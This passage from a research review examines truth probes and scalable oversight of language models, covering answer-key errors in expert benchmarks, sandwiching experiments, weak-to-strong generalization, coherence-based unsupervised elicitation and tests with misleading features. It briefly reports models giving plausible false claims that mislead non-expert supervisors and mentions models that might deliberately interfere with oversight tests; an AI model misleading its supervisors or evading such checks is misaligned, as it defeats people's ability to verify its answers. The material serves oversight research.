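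In Llama-3.1-8B, the truth of counting and arithmetic statements became readable only in much later layers than that of simple statements about cities. At layer 7, a direction that reverses when the sentence contains "not" explained about 38 percent of the variation related to truth, while a direction unaffected by negation explained about 10 percent. This accounts for the early probes that ranked negated statements backwards. By the middle layers, the second direction dominated. An experimenter who picks the layer using only easy statements could therefore choose one that is too early for hard statements.

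Probes failed on the harder tasks in two ways. A probe trained on counting two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counting five, while a probe trained on five-city statements reached 0.82. The activations therefore contained the answer, but training on the easier task did not produce a probe that could detect it. With three arithmetic operations, even a probe trained on the same kind of statement reached only 0.59 under one prompt, so the activations held little information that any linear probe could detect. The harder statements were also longer, so length may explain some of the decline. The largest model tested had about 9 billion parameters.

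Asking "Is the following correct?" before the statement also changed the direction. For simple facts, the directions with and without the question were almost perpendicular. The question helped probes trained on two-operation arithmetic transfer to simple facts, where they reached an AUROC of 0.96.

### Correct answers that the model never gives

A model's activations might contain the answer to a hard question even when the model cannot produce it. *Inside-Out* (Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues, 2025) tested this with about 1,700 questions on people's spouses, product makers, musicians' record labels and book authors. It defined a model's knowledge of a fact as the share of pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer in which the correct answer scores higher. The scores can come from the model's output probabilities or from a linear probe.

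One of their questions was "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. The two correct and four incorrect candidates form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, and the output probabilities ranked the correct answer higher in three of them. The probe did so in all eight and put "Volvo Buses" first, although the model had not produced that name in 1,000 attempts.

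Across three models with about 8 or 9 billion parameters each, the probe's knowledge score was on average 40 percent higher than the best score based on output probabilities. For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 sampled answers were wrong. In these cases, Gekhman and colleagues added the correct answer to the list by hand. The probe ranked this correct answer above every wrong one for 9 percent of all questions.

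Luck probably explains few of these cases. With 100 different wrong candidates, a random ranking would put the added answer first in only about 0.6 percent of all questions. The probe is also unlikely to have tracked probability instead of truth. Its correct training examples were the model's preferred answers and its wrong ones came from random sampling, so tracking probability would have lowered the score of an answer the model never gives.

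The model knows these answers by the ranking definition, but this ability is closer to recognizing a name on a list than to recalling it. Somebody still has to put the right answer on the list, which is easy for a yes-no question but may be impossible for an open question like what dark matter consists of. The facts also came from Wikidata, a public database, so many of them were probably in the models' training data. The experiment shows hidden recall but gives no evidence that a model works out things nobody has written down.

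The probe's first choice was correct for only 24 percent of the questions, compared with 21 percent for the model's default answer, although the sampled answers included a correct one for 44 percent. A model's failure to give the correct answer is therefore weak evidence that its activations lack that answer, and a high probe score is weak evidence that they contain it.

### Errors in the answer key

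All of these tests treat the key as correct. For city locations that is safe, but specialist questions are hard for specialists too.

GPQA is a set of graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer with a web search. Its makers had other specialists answer each question, and had skilled people from other fields try it with web access. Hase and colleagues cite an estimate that experts get at most 72 percent of the questions right, compared with about 90 percent on MMLU. These figures don't give the error rates of the answer keys, since an expert who disagrees with a key may be the one who is wrong. They do show that one specialist's agreement or disagreement is weak evidence about whether a key is correct.

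Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) collects questions from specialists in many fields, rejects those that leading models can already answer, and has experts review the rest. The model filter raises the share of questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers such a question correctly appears to fail. Suppose 10 of every 100 submitted questions have a wrong key and models solve 80 percent of the other 90. The filter keeps 18 sound questions and nearly all 10 with wrong keys, so the share with wrong keys rises from 10 percent to about 36 percent before expert review.

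Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists audit the HLE physics questions on which every attempt by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong. Each physicist checked questions in their own subfield. Of the 202 physics questions in the evaluation, they excluded 86 as flawed, because the answer key was wrong or the question was ambiguous or left out a necessary assumption. The model's score rose from 47 percent on the full set to 79 percent on the remaining 116.

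The new score depends heavily on the auditors' judgement. If the model had got none of the excluded questions right, removing them would by itself have raised its score to about 82 percent. The auditors also saw the model's answers, which may have influenced them. But they did not examine questions the model sometimes got right, so they could have missed other flaws.

A smaller study shows that even carefully collected answer keys contain mistakes. For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) gathered 50 unpublished calculations from specialists in theoretical physics. A typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programming tools, solved 49. The researchers had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but in each case the specialists found subtle errors in their own solutions and, after correcting them,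 confirmed that Astra's answer was right.

This correction was convincing because the answers are numbers that are hard to guess. If an expert's revised calculation produces the model's number, coincidence is very unlikely. Agreement on a yes-no question is much weaker evidence, because two careless answers agree half the time. The two calculations must still be independent, and some of the specialists had used AI tools to solve their problems.

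In some fields, experts can't check an answer by redoing a calculation. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers which of two AI safety research proposals they preferred. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the benchmark includes only the judgements they felt strongly about, which left 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues estimate that a human researcher would still match these labels only 77 percent of the time. The best model they report, Claude Fable 5, matched 60 percent, and with so few pairs its true rate could be anywhere from about 50 to 69 percent.

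The labels in TASTE are expert preferences by definition. They suit TASTE's own purpose but would be a poor source of hidden answers for testing a truth probe, as would the forecasting benchmarks that use opinion as the standard.

### What a flawed key does to the score

Suppose experts have labelled 1,000 statements as true or false and got 100 wrong. A perfect truth feature differs from the experts' labels on those 100 and scores 90 percent. A feature that always matches the experts' labels scores 100 percent, so the test wrongly ranks it above the perfect truth feature.

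Imperfect features have the same problem. The table also includes a truth feature that is right 95 percent of the time and an expert-opinion feature that matches the experts 95 percent of the time, assuming both err at random.

| Feature | Score with the original key | Disagreements with the key | Disagreements where the key is wrong | Score with a corrected key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth, perfect | 90% | 100 | 100 | 100% |
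| Truth, 95% accurate | 86% | 140 | 95 | 95% |
| Expert opinion, perfect copy | 100% | 0 | 0 | 90% |
| Expert opinion, 95% faithful | 95% | 50 | 5 | 86% |

Disagreements between the probe and the answer key help show whether the probe tracks truth or expert opinion. When the accurate but imperfect truth feature contradicts the key, the key is wrong in 95 of 140 cases (68 percent). When the noisy copy of expert opinion contradicts the key, the key is wrong in only 10 percent of cases. An experimenter could therefore give the disputed statements to new specialists, who would solve them without seeing the key or the probe's output. If their answers often matched the probe's, that would be good evidence that the probe tracks more than the opinion of the people who wrote the key.

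Checking only the disagreements would be unfair, however, because corrections could only raise the probe's score. The specialists should also check a random sample of the statements on which the probe and the answer key agree. Even then, an audit can catch calculation errors but will probably miss mistakes shared by the whole field.

### Why hard questions stop being useful

Expert questions become less useful for testing probes as models improve. If a model answers nearly every question correctly, a probe that detects the answer the model is about to give will score nearly as well as a truth probe. At Astra's success rate in TheoPhysEval, a tester would need about 1,500 problems to find 30 that it gets wrong. The one problem it missed is also a poor test item, because the solution depends on a loose reading of the question.

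As a model gets more questions right, errors in the answer key account for a larger share of its apparent mistakes. Suppose the key to a set of yes-no questions is wrong 10 percent of the time, and the model's errors are unrelated to the key's. The key is at fault in 10 percent of their disagreements if the model is right on half the questions, but in 84 percent if the model is right on 98 percent. A researcher who searched the second model's activations for hidden knowledge on the questions it "failed" would mostly be studying the experts' mistakes.

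Questions also become less useful once their answers are published. Chandra and colleagues asked their contributors not to publish the solutions soon, but one solution appeared after the experiments, and the problems themselves are now online, so a later model may have been trained on the answers. Hase and colleagues could not rule this out for their older questions either.

The questions stay useful for longer when probes are tested on weaker models. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 27 of the 50 physics problems with the same kinds of tools, leaving plenty of wrong answers to study. But if a probe fails on such a model, the model may not have worked out the answer. The same difficulty would arise even with Astra if the probe were applied while the model read each proposed answer in one pass, because Astra solved the problems by writing and running programs.

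Replacing questions that no longer challenge models requires problems that models fail but experts can still solve reliably. Such problems are becoming scarce in fields like theoretical physics. Experimenters can instead keep their existing questions and have people who know less than the experts supervise the model.

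## Sandwiching experiments

Ajeya Cotra, who co-wrote the vault example, proposed this kind of experiment in 2021 and called it sandwiching. The experimenter chooses a task on which a model knows more than non-experts but less than experts. The non-experts supervise the model, and the experts take no part until the end, when they score the result.

Cotra's main example was medical advice. A language model is trained on far more medical research than any doctor has read, but also on outdated studies and uninformed social media posts. People without medical training try to get reliable advice from it, and doctors then judge how well they did. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) turned the proposal into a protocol in which the non-experts may not use any help from the experts, including anything the experts have already written. This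 rule matters because nobody could provide such help on questions that no expert can answer.

### A sandwiching test for a truth probe

A sandwiching test of a truth probe would start with several candidate features found without labels. Non-experts would label the statements they feel able to judge, and the experimenter would choose the feature that best agrees with those labels as the probe. The experimenter would then freeze the probe, apply it to statements that only the experts can judge, and score it against the experts' answers, which would be hidden until then.

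If some of the non-experts' labels reflect common misconceptions, a feature that perfectly tracks lay opinion matches the labels better than one that tracks truth, so the experimenter picks the wrong feature. A flawed answer key favours expert opinion in the same way. If lay opinion is right about 60 percent of the experts' statements, the chosen probe scores 60 percent on them and the experimenter discovers the mistake. Without the experts, the experimenter would have seen only that the probe matched the labels perfectly.

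Stricter labelling alone does not solve this problem. If the non-experts label only statements on which lay opinion is right, both features agree with every label, and the choice between them is arbitrary. The most useful statements are those that people get wrong at first but can work out for themselves. For example, many people doubt that a random group of 23 is more likely than not to include two people with the same birthday, but anyone can check this with enough lists of birthdays.

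The experimenter should also choose a second probe using experts' labels on a separate set of statements. If the second probe does well and the first does badly, the problem was the non-experts' labels. If both do badly, none of the candidate probes may track truth, or the model may not encode the answers. As in other tests that experts score, the experts' answers can contain errors, and a good result cannot show whether the probe tracks truth or expert opinion.

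Cotra hoped that a method that worked in several fields, and for non-experts of several levels of ability, would keep working once models surpassed the experts. Researchers could test part of this with probes by raising the level of expertise in steps. School students could first supply the labels, with undergraduates supplying the hidden answers. Undergraduates could then supply the labels, with professors supplying the hidden answers. Success at every step would make it more plausible, but would not prove, that researchers could use professors' labels to choose a probe for questions professors can't answer.

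A brief search found no study that ran this test with human labellers. The published sandwiching experiments show what kind of labels non-experts produce with a model's help. One related experiment fitted linear probes to labels from a weaker model.

### Non-experts with a chatbot

Bowman and colleagues gave people four-option multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions, and QuALITY, a reading test about stories of around 5,000 words. Each story takes 15 to 30 minutes to read, but participants had five minutes per question, so they could not read the whole story.

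Five contractors worked on each test. They answered 100 questions while chatting with a 52-billion-parameter assistant from Anthropic, then a different 100 without it. The published answer keys took the place of the experts. The contractors could question the model however they liked but could not train it or inspect its activations.

| Condition | MMLU | QuALITY with time limit |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
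| Model asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, combined vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

(The combined vote gives more weight to confident answers. The "experts" for QuALITY are people without the time limit.)

People using the model scored about 10 percentage points above the model's best score on its own. Bowman and colleagues excluded from these figures one participant on each test who scored far above the others without help (84 percent on MMLU and 89 percent on QuALITY), because sandwiching requires supervisors who know less than the model. With them included, people alone would have averaged about 63 percent on MMLU and 57 percent on QuALITY.

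Participants developed some sensible ways of questioning the model. On MMLU, they posed each option as a separate true-false question and restarted the conversation between questions to expose contradictions. This is a manual version of the consistency check in CCS. On QuALITY, they asked for a quotation that supported the answer, then searched for it in the story.

The labels were still unreliable where people were most confident. The combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99 percent on 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, but it was right on only 81 percent of those questions. Some errors occurred because the model made plausible false claims that participants didn't know enough to challenge.

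Participants also saw the correct answer after each question, and nobody could give them that feedback on unresolvable questions. They seem to have learned little from it, since their accuracy rose by an average of only 0.7 percent between the first and second halves of the questions. But it did let them see which ways of questioning the model worked.

### Answering or deferring

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, reanalysed the transcripts and suggested a simpler explanation for the gains on MMLU. Participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer on the rest.

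Across the 399 MMLU answers examined, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they got the question right and 5.6 when they got it wrong. They were most accurate when they sent none. A repeat of the experiment with a stronger model showed the same pattern. If participants had cross-examined the model carefully, longer conversations should have led to more accurate answers. But participants may have talked longer about harder questions, which could have hidden this effect, and the analysis cannot rule that out.

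A rough calculation shows how far deference could go. Suppose participants either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2 percent alone, they must know 43 percent of the answers. If they defer to the model on the other 57 percent and it is right on 57.2 percent of those, the total is

0.43 + 0.57 × 0.572 = 0.76

The actual score was 75.4 percent, which participants could have reached without catching any of the model's errors. This assumes the model does equally well on questions people know and questions they don't.

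On QuALITY, the same calculation gives 72 percent, against an actual score of 76.8. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and accuracy, and argue that people who had not read the story gained little by answering from their own knowledge. Checking quotations may have produced a real gain. But the calculation gives 77 percent if we use the model's score from its best attempts at reasoning, so deference could explain this result too.

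Deferring to the model when unsure is more accurate than using the model alone only while people know things that the model doesn't. Suppose people feel sure about 43 percent of the questions and are right on 95 percent of those, while a stronger model is right on 98 percent of all questions. If people answer when they feel sure and defer otherwise, they score 96.7 percent, which is lower than the 98 percent they would get by always deferring. They also catch none of the model's errors on the questions they don't know, where supervision is most needed.

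When people defer to the model, their labels are the model's own answers, which is a serious problem for choosing a truth probe. A feature that detects the answer the model is about to give will match these labels even when they are wrong, so the experimenter will prefer it to a feature that tracks truth.

### Research that made people more confident in errors

Recchia and colleagues ran two more experiments on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation from Lojban, an artificial language. Each question had two options, and the participants were unlikely to know the answer.

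In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each while chatting with GPT-3.5. The model alone was right 75 percent of the time, but people using it were right 69 percent. A second group also saw the model's arguments for both options and scored 73 percent, which was not significantly different from the model alone.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers had more time. Each worked on 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, they stated their initial confidence, read an answer from GPT-4, and did about 20 minutes of online research before giving a final judgement. They knew the model was usually but not always right. Half of them also received six research questions, written by GPT-4, to help them check its answer.

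The list did not improve accuracy. Participants who received it answered 73 percent of the questions correctly, compared with 74 percent for those who did not and 75 percent for the model itself. After doing their research, both groups were more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong, though the increase was smaller in those cases. Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the answer and took this as support for it. In most cases, they may not have known where to look. Specialists reviewing the 12 questions GPT-4 got wrong judged that only 39 percent of its suggested research questions were likely to lead a non-expert to the right answer.

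The results do not rule out human supervision of stronger models. Recchia and colleagues tested simple methods on very specialised questions, and earlier studies had found that a debate between two models helped human judges. But those studies compared debate with an adviser who had to argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge who always deferred to the adviser would have done badly. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which a method helped human judges do better than they did with an advanced model that argued for whichever answer it preferred.

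Hidden answers that include experts' notes on errors would show whether supervisors reject a wrong answer for the right reason. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) provides such notes for long solutions to problems in medicine, mathematics, science, programming and other fields. It also includes about 4,000 sentences on law, surgery and Lojban, each judged by experts and taken from questions they considered reliable. An experimenter could have non-experts label the sentences they understand, use these labels to choose a probe, and score the probe on the remaining sentences.

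### Replacing the non-experts with a weaker model

Experiments with people take weeks to organise, but an experimenter could try a new method in hours if a weaker model played the non-expert. Samuel Bowman, who led the experiment with the chatbot, proposed this "artificial sandwiching" in 2022. For example, a small model might judge a debate between two larger ones, or a model that can read only short texts might question one that has read a whole book.

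Bowman also pointed out that if the two models differ only in ability, the weaker one's best strategy is to ask the stronger one for the answer and accept it. To make supervision necessary, the experimenter may have to give the stronger model a reason to mislead, for example by assigning it the wrong side of a debate. Even then, the experiment doesn't show how people behave.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied a similar arrangement in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. They finetuned a small model on correct labels, used it to label new examples, and finetuned a larger model on those imperfect labels. As in the easy-to-hard experiments, they measured the share of an accuracy gap recovered. Here the gap was between the small model and the larger model trained on correct labels.

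The larger models almost always outperformed their supervisors, by a margin that depended on the task. On 22 sets of language questions, the largest model recovered a median of about 25 percent of the gap when the smallest one supervised it. This rose to nearly 80 percent with an extra training term that rewarded the larger model for confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the labels. On chess puzzles, larger models recovered almost none of the gap with the smallest supervisors. They usually recovered about 10 percent when predicting which chatbot replies people prefer.

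The larger models copied some of their supervisors' errors, and copied more as training went on. On the language questions, stopping training when the model best matched the correct answers increased the recovered share by 15 percentage points. Burns and colleagues call this cheating, because nobody would have those answers for a real task. They consulted the correct answers many times while developing their own methods, but kept their largest model and about half of the language tasks out of that process.

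### Linear probes on weak labels

One experiment in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* comes close to a sandwiching test of a truth probe. Burns and colleagues trained linear probes on a strong model's final-layer activations, some with a weak model's labels and others with correct labels, and scored them all against the correct answers. The probes trained on weak labels did worse. Those trained on correct labels averaged 72 percent, compared with 82 percent for finetuning the whole model on correct labels, so the final layer did not represent the answers fully linearly.

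They then finetuned the strong model on the weak labels and fitted a probe using correct labels. This probe reached 78 percent, closing 60 percent of the gap between 72 and 82 percent. Finetuning on flawed labels had apparently made the right answers easier to read from the activations. But fitting the probe still required correct labels, so the experiment doesn't show that a supervisor who makes mistakes could choose the right direction.

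The experiment differs from the proposed test in three other ways. It used the weak labels to train the probes directly, rather than to choose between a few candidate features. Many of its tasks were about something other than factual truth, such as the sentiment of a text. The probes read only the final layer, whereas truth probes often work better in the middle layers.

### How weak models differ from people

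Burns and colleagues list two main ways in which their experiments may be easier than the real problem. First, a model trained on human writing is likely to be good at predicting what people would say, but has had no similar training in predicting what a small model would say. A strong model may therefore imitate human supervisors' errors more easily than a weak model's. In the experiments, larger models copied fewer of their supervisors' errors than smaller ones did, but this may not hold with human supervisors.

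This difference matters especially for truth probes, because a language model is much less likely to contain a feature for a small classifier's verdicts than one for what people would conclude. A probe could pass a test with weak-model labels because the model had no feature for those verdicts that the probe could mistake for truth, then fail with human labels.

The second difference is that the strong models' training text probably included answers to similar questions, since it contains human explanations of science, ethics and much else. Knowledge that a future model works out for itself might be harder to extract. Burns and colleagues partly address this with an image recognition experiment, in which they used an old image classifier to supervise a model that had learned from images without labels. The stronger model still did much better than its supervisor. But people could easily have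 labelled those images, so the result is weak evidence about questions whose answers nobody knows.

Burns and colleagues note that nobody knows how future models will be built or how that will affect what the models learn from weak labels. They suggest testing the whole approach by having eight- or nine-year-olds supervise today's strongest models. The children could provide the labels for choosing a probe, and adults could provide the hidden answers.

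Later studies have examined where the gains come from. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that similarity between the supervisor and the student strongly predicts the gain. Some of the gain seems to come from the weak model passing on knowledge that the strong one lacked, so a high recovered share does not measure only what the strong model already knew. This matters less for a linear probe on an unchanged model, because a probe has little capacity to learn new facts.

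Theory supports the warning about overfitting. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derived limits on the strong model's errors that depend on the weak model's quality, and concluded that the strong model should not train too long on weak labels.

*On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) tracked models through their initial training and found that the accuracy of last-layer linear probes and the benefit from weak labels both rose quickly and then levelled off. Probe accuracy predicted that benefit better than standard evaluation loss, which measures a model's prediction errors on text kept out of its training. A probe might therefore help show when a model is ready for weak supervision. But many abilities improve early in training, so the correlation does not show that one caused the other. The data also concerned preferences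 between chatbot replies, not factual truth.

### Labels from the model itself

If non-experts' labels are unreliable, researchers can instead train models without them. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner et al., 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which has a model label a set of examples so that the labels fit together, then finetunes the model on those labels.

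ICM scores a set of labels by

U = αP − I

P measures how well the model can predict each label from all the others. It is the sum of the log probabilities the model gives the labels. I counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same question that are both labelled "True", and α sets the weight of P. If the model gives each of four labels a 90 percent probability, P is 4 ln 0.9 = −0.42. If it gives each only 50 percent, P is 4 ln 0.5 = −2.77, so the first set of labels is better.

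Trying every possible set of labels would take far too long, so the algorithm starts with about eight random labels, then adds or revises one at a time and repairs any contradictions. It keeps changes that improve the score and sometimes accepts one that lowers it, especially early on, to avoid getting stuck.

Like CCS, ICM rewards consistency, but it also requires all the labels to fit one concept that the model recognises. A rule that labels answers by their number of letters would satisfy CCS perfectly, but would score poorly under ICM if the model did not recognise the pattern. The words "True" and "False" also have their usual meanings for the model, which makes swapping the two groups less likely.

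On TruthfulQA, the finetuned model scored 90.9 percent, close to the 92.0 percent it reached with correct labels. CCS scored 63.0 percent, even though Wen and colleagues used the correct answers to choose its best layer and direction. On checking solutions to school math problems, ICM scored 77.0 percent, compared with 78.1 percent for correct labels and 67.0 percent for CCS. The comparison with CCS is somewhat uneven because ICM changed the model, while CCS only fitted a linear probe.

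Neither task shows that ICM can go beyond human knowledge, because people wrote the answer keys. Wen and colleagues therefore added a task on which the model outperforms people. It had to decide which of two blog posts was written by a man and which by a woman. The hidden answers came from the bloggers' self-reported gender. Five annotators were 60 percent accurate on 100 pairs, where guessing gives 50. The model reached about 80 percent with ICM, almost the same as with correct labels.

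This is an unusually good proxy question because the answer is a recorded fact rather than an expert judgement. A feature that tracked the annotators' opinions would score about 60 percent, so a score of 80 percent rules out such a feature. Wen and colleagues did not report a CCS result for this task, but the task would suit a truth probe. An experimenter could train the probe on plain facts, freeze it, and apply it to statements such as "A man wrote the first post".

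The task still differs from an unresolvable question because the model has probably read many texts whose authors' gender was clear, and could learn from them how writing relates to gender, whereas it has read no answers to questions that nobody has resolved. A probe could also score 80 percent by using a feature for how masculine a text seems, which may have nothing to do with truth in general.

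ICM fails when the model has no reason to single out the intended concept. Wen and colleagues invented a preference for poems that mention the sun and asked the model to judge which of two poems was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Truth is a much more familiar concept than this preference, but so is expert consensus, and the two would produce almost the same labels on TruthfulQA.

*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) explains in theory why such methods work. It treats coherence as a preference for labels that are easy to describe using the pretrained model, and proves that such self-improvement succeeds when the model's prior closely approximates the process that generated the data. That condition may not hold on questions where the training text is systematically wrong, and the most coherent labels could then repeat the error. Canavan and colleagues have since tested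 unsupervised methods on data designed to mislead them.

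## Tests that add misleading features and statements with no truth value

Most benchmarks in these experiments are simpler than a set of unresolvable questions would be. Correctness tends to be the most prominent difference between items, true and false items are about equally common, and every item has an answer. Canavan and colleagues suspected that these conditions make label-free and easy-to-hard methods look better than they are. In February 2026 they published tests that remove the conditions one at a time.

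The tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, without conversational training. The probes included CCS, PCA and an easy-to-hard probe trained on labelled number comparisons. The tests also included prompting methods. In one of these, bootstrapped prompting, the model labels some examples, and those labels are added to its next prompt to help it label more. This takes much less compute than Internal Coherence Maximization and often produces labels of similar accuracy.

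The label-free probes benefited somewhat from the correct answers, because Canavan and colleagues used those answers to decide which end of each direction meant "true". The researchers also read the activations at the layer where CCS did best on ordinary mathematics problems.

### Features that stand out more than truth

In the first test, the 8-billion-parameter model was given a school mathematics problem with one correct and one incorrect solution, and the method had to identify the correct one. Canavan and colleagues then added a feature unrelated to correctness. In one version, they wrote in the prompt that a professor had given the answer from one of the two solutions, chosen at random. This cut the accuracy of most methods by more than 10 percentage points. Adding exclamation marks and other punctuation to a random solution changed most methods' accuracy by less than 5 points, and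 rewriting it in the past or future tense changed it by less than 2.

The professor is right half the time, so a method that always followed the professor would score 50 percent. If a method that is normally 80 percent accurate follows the professor on a third of the problems, its accuracy drops to

(2/3) × 0.80 + (1/3) × 0.50 = 0.70

A drop of 10 points can therefore mean that the professor's opinion determines a large share of the verdicts. In 2023, Farquhar and colleagues had misled label-free probes with a character's opinion, but here the opinion also affected prompting and the probe trained on number comparisons.

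Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion is more salient to the model than punctuation or tense. But they have no separate measure of salience, so their explanation does not predict which features will mislead probes in a new dataset.

Another experiment used features that occur naturally in political remarks from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Each remark had one label for factual accuracy and another, uncorrelated with the first, for political leaning. When the prompt asked whether a remark was left-wing, every method's verdicts matched the leaning labels better than the accuracy labels. When it asked whether the remark was factually correct, the verdicts of every method except combinations of many PCA probes still matched the leaning labels better.

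A test on comments from news sites gave a similar result. The task was to identify sexually explicit comments, but every label-free and easy-to-hard method except bootstrapped prompting matched the toxicity labels about as well as the explicitness labels, or better.

The political result may partly reflect ignorance, because a small model may not know whether an obscure remark about a state budget is accurate. That would make the result more relevant to unresolvable questions, because when a model has no answer to a politically charged question, a probe can still give a possible answer a confident score that depends on which political side would say it.

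### Training sets with very few true or false items

Nobody knows what share of a set of unresolvable claims is true, and it could be far from half. This should be a problem for CCS and for PCA on contrast pairs, because both methods normalize by subtracting the average "Yes" and "No" activations.

Suppose the activations have a truth component of +1 for a true sentence and −1 for a false one. If every claim in the training set is incorrect, every "Yes" version has −1 and every "No" version has +1. These are also the two averages, so subtracting them leaves zero everywhere, and the training data no longer contain any information about truth. If a share p of the claims is correct, the variance that remains along the truth direction is

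4p(1 − p)

This is 1 when half the claims are correct, 0.36 when 90 percent are, and 0.04 when 99 percent are. PCA finds the direction with the most variance, so it should become steadily more likely to pick a different direction as the share of correct claims rises above half.

Canavan and colleagues varied the share of correct solutions in the mathematics training set from 0 to 100 percent, and the results supported only half of the prediction. CCS and PCA did much worse when all the training solutions were correct than when half were. But when all were incorrect, both methods did at least as well as on balanced data. One possible explanation is that the model represents some wrong solutions as more wrong than others, while it represents correct ones more alike. Some variation related to truth would then remain after normalization.

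An experimenter can balance a set of simple statements between true and false, without knowing which are true, by adding the negation of each one. Exactly one statement in each pair is then true, if the original statement has a truth value. But this makes negation a prominent feature of the data, and the CCS probes in Levinstein and Herrmann's experiments tracked it.

Canavan and colleagues also tried a more realistic task, telling safe sequences of computer commands from malicious ones. When 99 or 100 percent of the training sequences were safe, no method that used them had an AUROC above 0.75. The probe trained on number comparisons did not use these sequences, so the imbalance could not affect it. It reached 0.87 on the larger model but only 0.67 on the smaller one, where CCS with balanced data could reach 0.75.

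Imbalance was not the only difficulty. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) write in a blog post on the study, *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, that results were already poor on balanced data because of other salient features, such as length. The data also contain a shortcut that could help a probe. In 58 percent of the safe sequences, a weaker model had written at least one command, and this was true of none of the malicious ones. A detector that recognized only the weaker model's commands would have an AUROC of

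0.58 + 0.42/2 = 0.79

The score of 0.87 is higher than that, but it may not be due entirely to a feature for truth.

### Mathematics mixed with politics

To imitate questions that the model could not answer with confidence, Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to mathematics problems with normative political claims, such as that the law should treat the right to bear arms as fundamental to personal liberty. They wanted a method to give correct solutions high scores, incorrect ones low scores, and the political claims intermediate scores.

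AUROC on the mathematics problems measures the first two requirements. For the third, Canavan and colleagues introduced relative confidence. If G is the set of scores for the mathematics solutions and P the set for the political claims, with averages μ_G and μ_P, then

relative confidence = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var is the variance, the average squared distance from the mean. The denominator is the variance of all the scores when mathematics and politics have equal weight, and the numerator is the part that comes from differences among the mathematics scores.

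Suppose correct mathematical solutions score 2 and incorrect ones −2, in equal numbers, so that Var(G) is 4. If every political claim scores 0, relative confidence is 1, which is ideal. If half the political claims score 2 and the other half −2, it is 0.5, because the political scores are as far from 0 as the mathematical ones. If every political claim scores 4, the method has separated politics from mathematics instead of assessing whether the claims are true, and relative confidence falls to 2/(2 + 4) = 0.33.

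On the 70-billion-parameter model, some methods had an AUROC above 0.8 on mathematics, but no label-free or easy-to-hard method reached a relative confidence of 60 percent. When the two averages are equal, 60 percent means that the political scores are 82 percent as spread out as the mathematics scores. An experimenter could not have detected the low relative confidence from the mathematics results alone.

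The methods failed in different ways. CCS mostly separated mathematics from politics. Bootstrapped prompting did well on mathematics but treated the political claims as factual, and Canavan and colleagues report that it classified all the politically liberal answers as correct. This is a bad sign for methods that reward coherence, since political opinions can be coherent too.

A probe trained with correct labels for the mathematics and a target of 0.5 for every political claim did well on both measures. The activations therefore contain a direction that separates right from wrong solutions and leaves political claims in the middle. However, this direction could represent only correct arithmetic, in which case it would not be expected to respond to political claims. The scoring also relies on a disputed philosophical position, because people who think some normative claims are true would not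 want a probe to give all such claims intermediate scores.

### Partial remedies

Canavan and colleagues tested two ideas for making the methods more robust. One was to train a single probe on both labelled easy questions and unlabelled hard ones, by minimizing a weighted sum of the supervised loss and the CCS loss.

The other was to combine many probes, in the hope that at least some of them track truth. They took 128 or 256 directions, either random ones or the leading PCA directions, and added up their scores with weights. One way of choosing the weights relied on consensus, flipping any probe that disagreed with the rest of the group on most examples. Another used each probe's AUROC on the number comparisons, with weights proportional to

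e^((AUROC − 0.5)/0.1)

A probe with an AUROC of 0.9 on the number comparisons thus counts e³, or about 20, times as much as one with 0.6.

This last version resembles the proposal to list candidate features without labels and then use a few trusted labels to choose among them. It could in principle remove a feature such as political leaning, which is unrelated to whether one number is larger than another, but it could not remove a feature for expert consensus.

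Combinations of PCA probes avoided the political feature in the PolitiFact remarks, but not the toxicity feature in the news comments. Neither idea worked reliably across the tests. Canavan and colleagues also tried an existing method that groups similar activations and normalizes each group separately, but it did not appreciably change the influence of the professor's opinion.

They list several limits. The study did not include methods that finetune the whole model or learn from a weaker model's labels, and it did not consider a model that deliberately interferes with the test. The mixture of school mathematics and politics is artificial, and its two halves are easy to tell apart. An untested remedy is to ask the model for rough labels and use them to rebalance the training set, but those labels could themselves follow a misleading feature.

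### Unusual wording and irrelevant sentences

Unresolvable questions may also be worded in ways that are rare in training text. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, made true and false statements look less familiar by adding typos and stray punctuation, changing the word order, and translating them into French and Spanish. They trained and tested their probes on the altered text, so a low score could not result from training the probes only on normal text.

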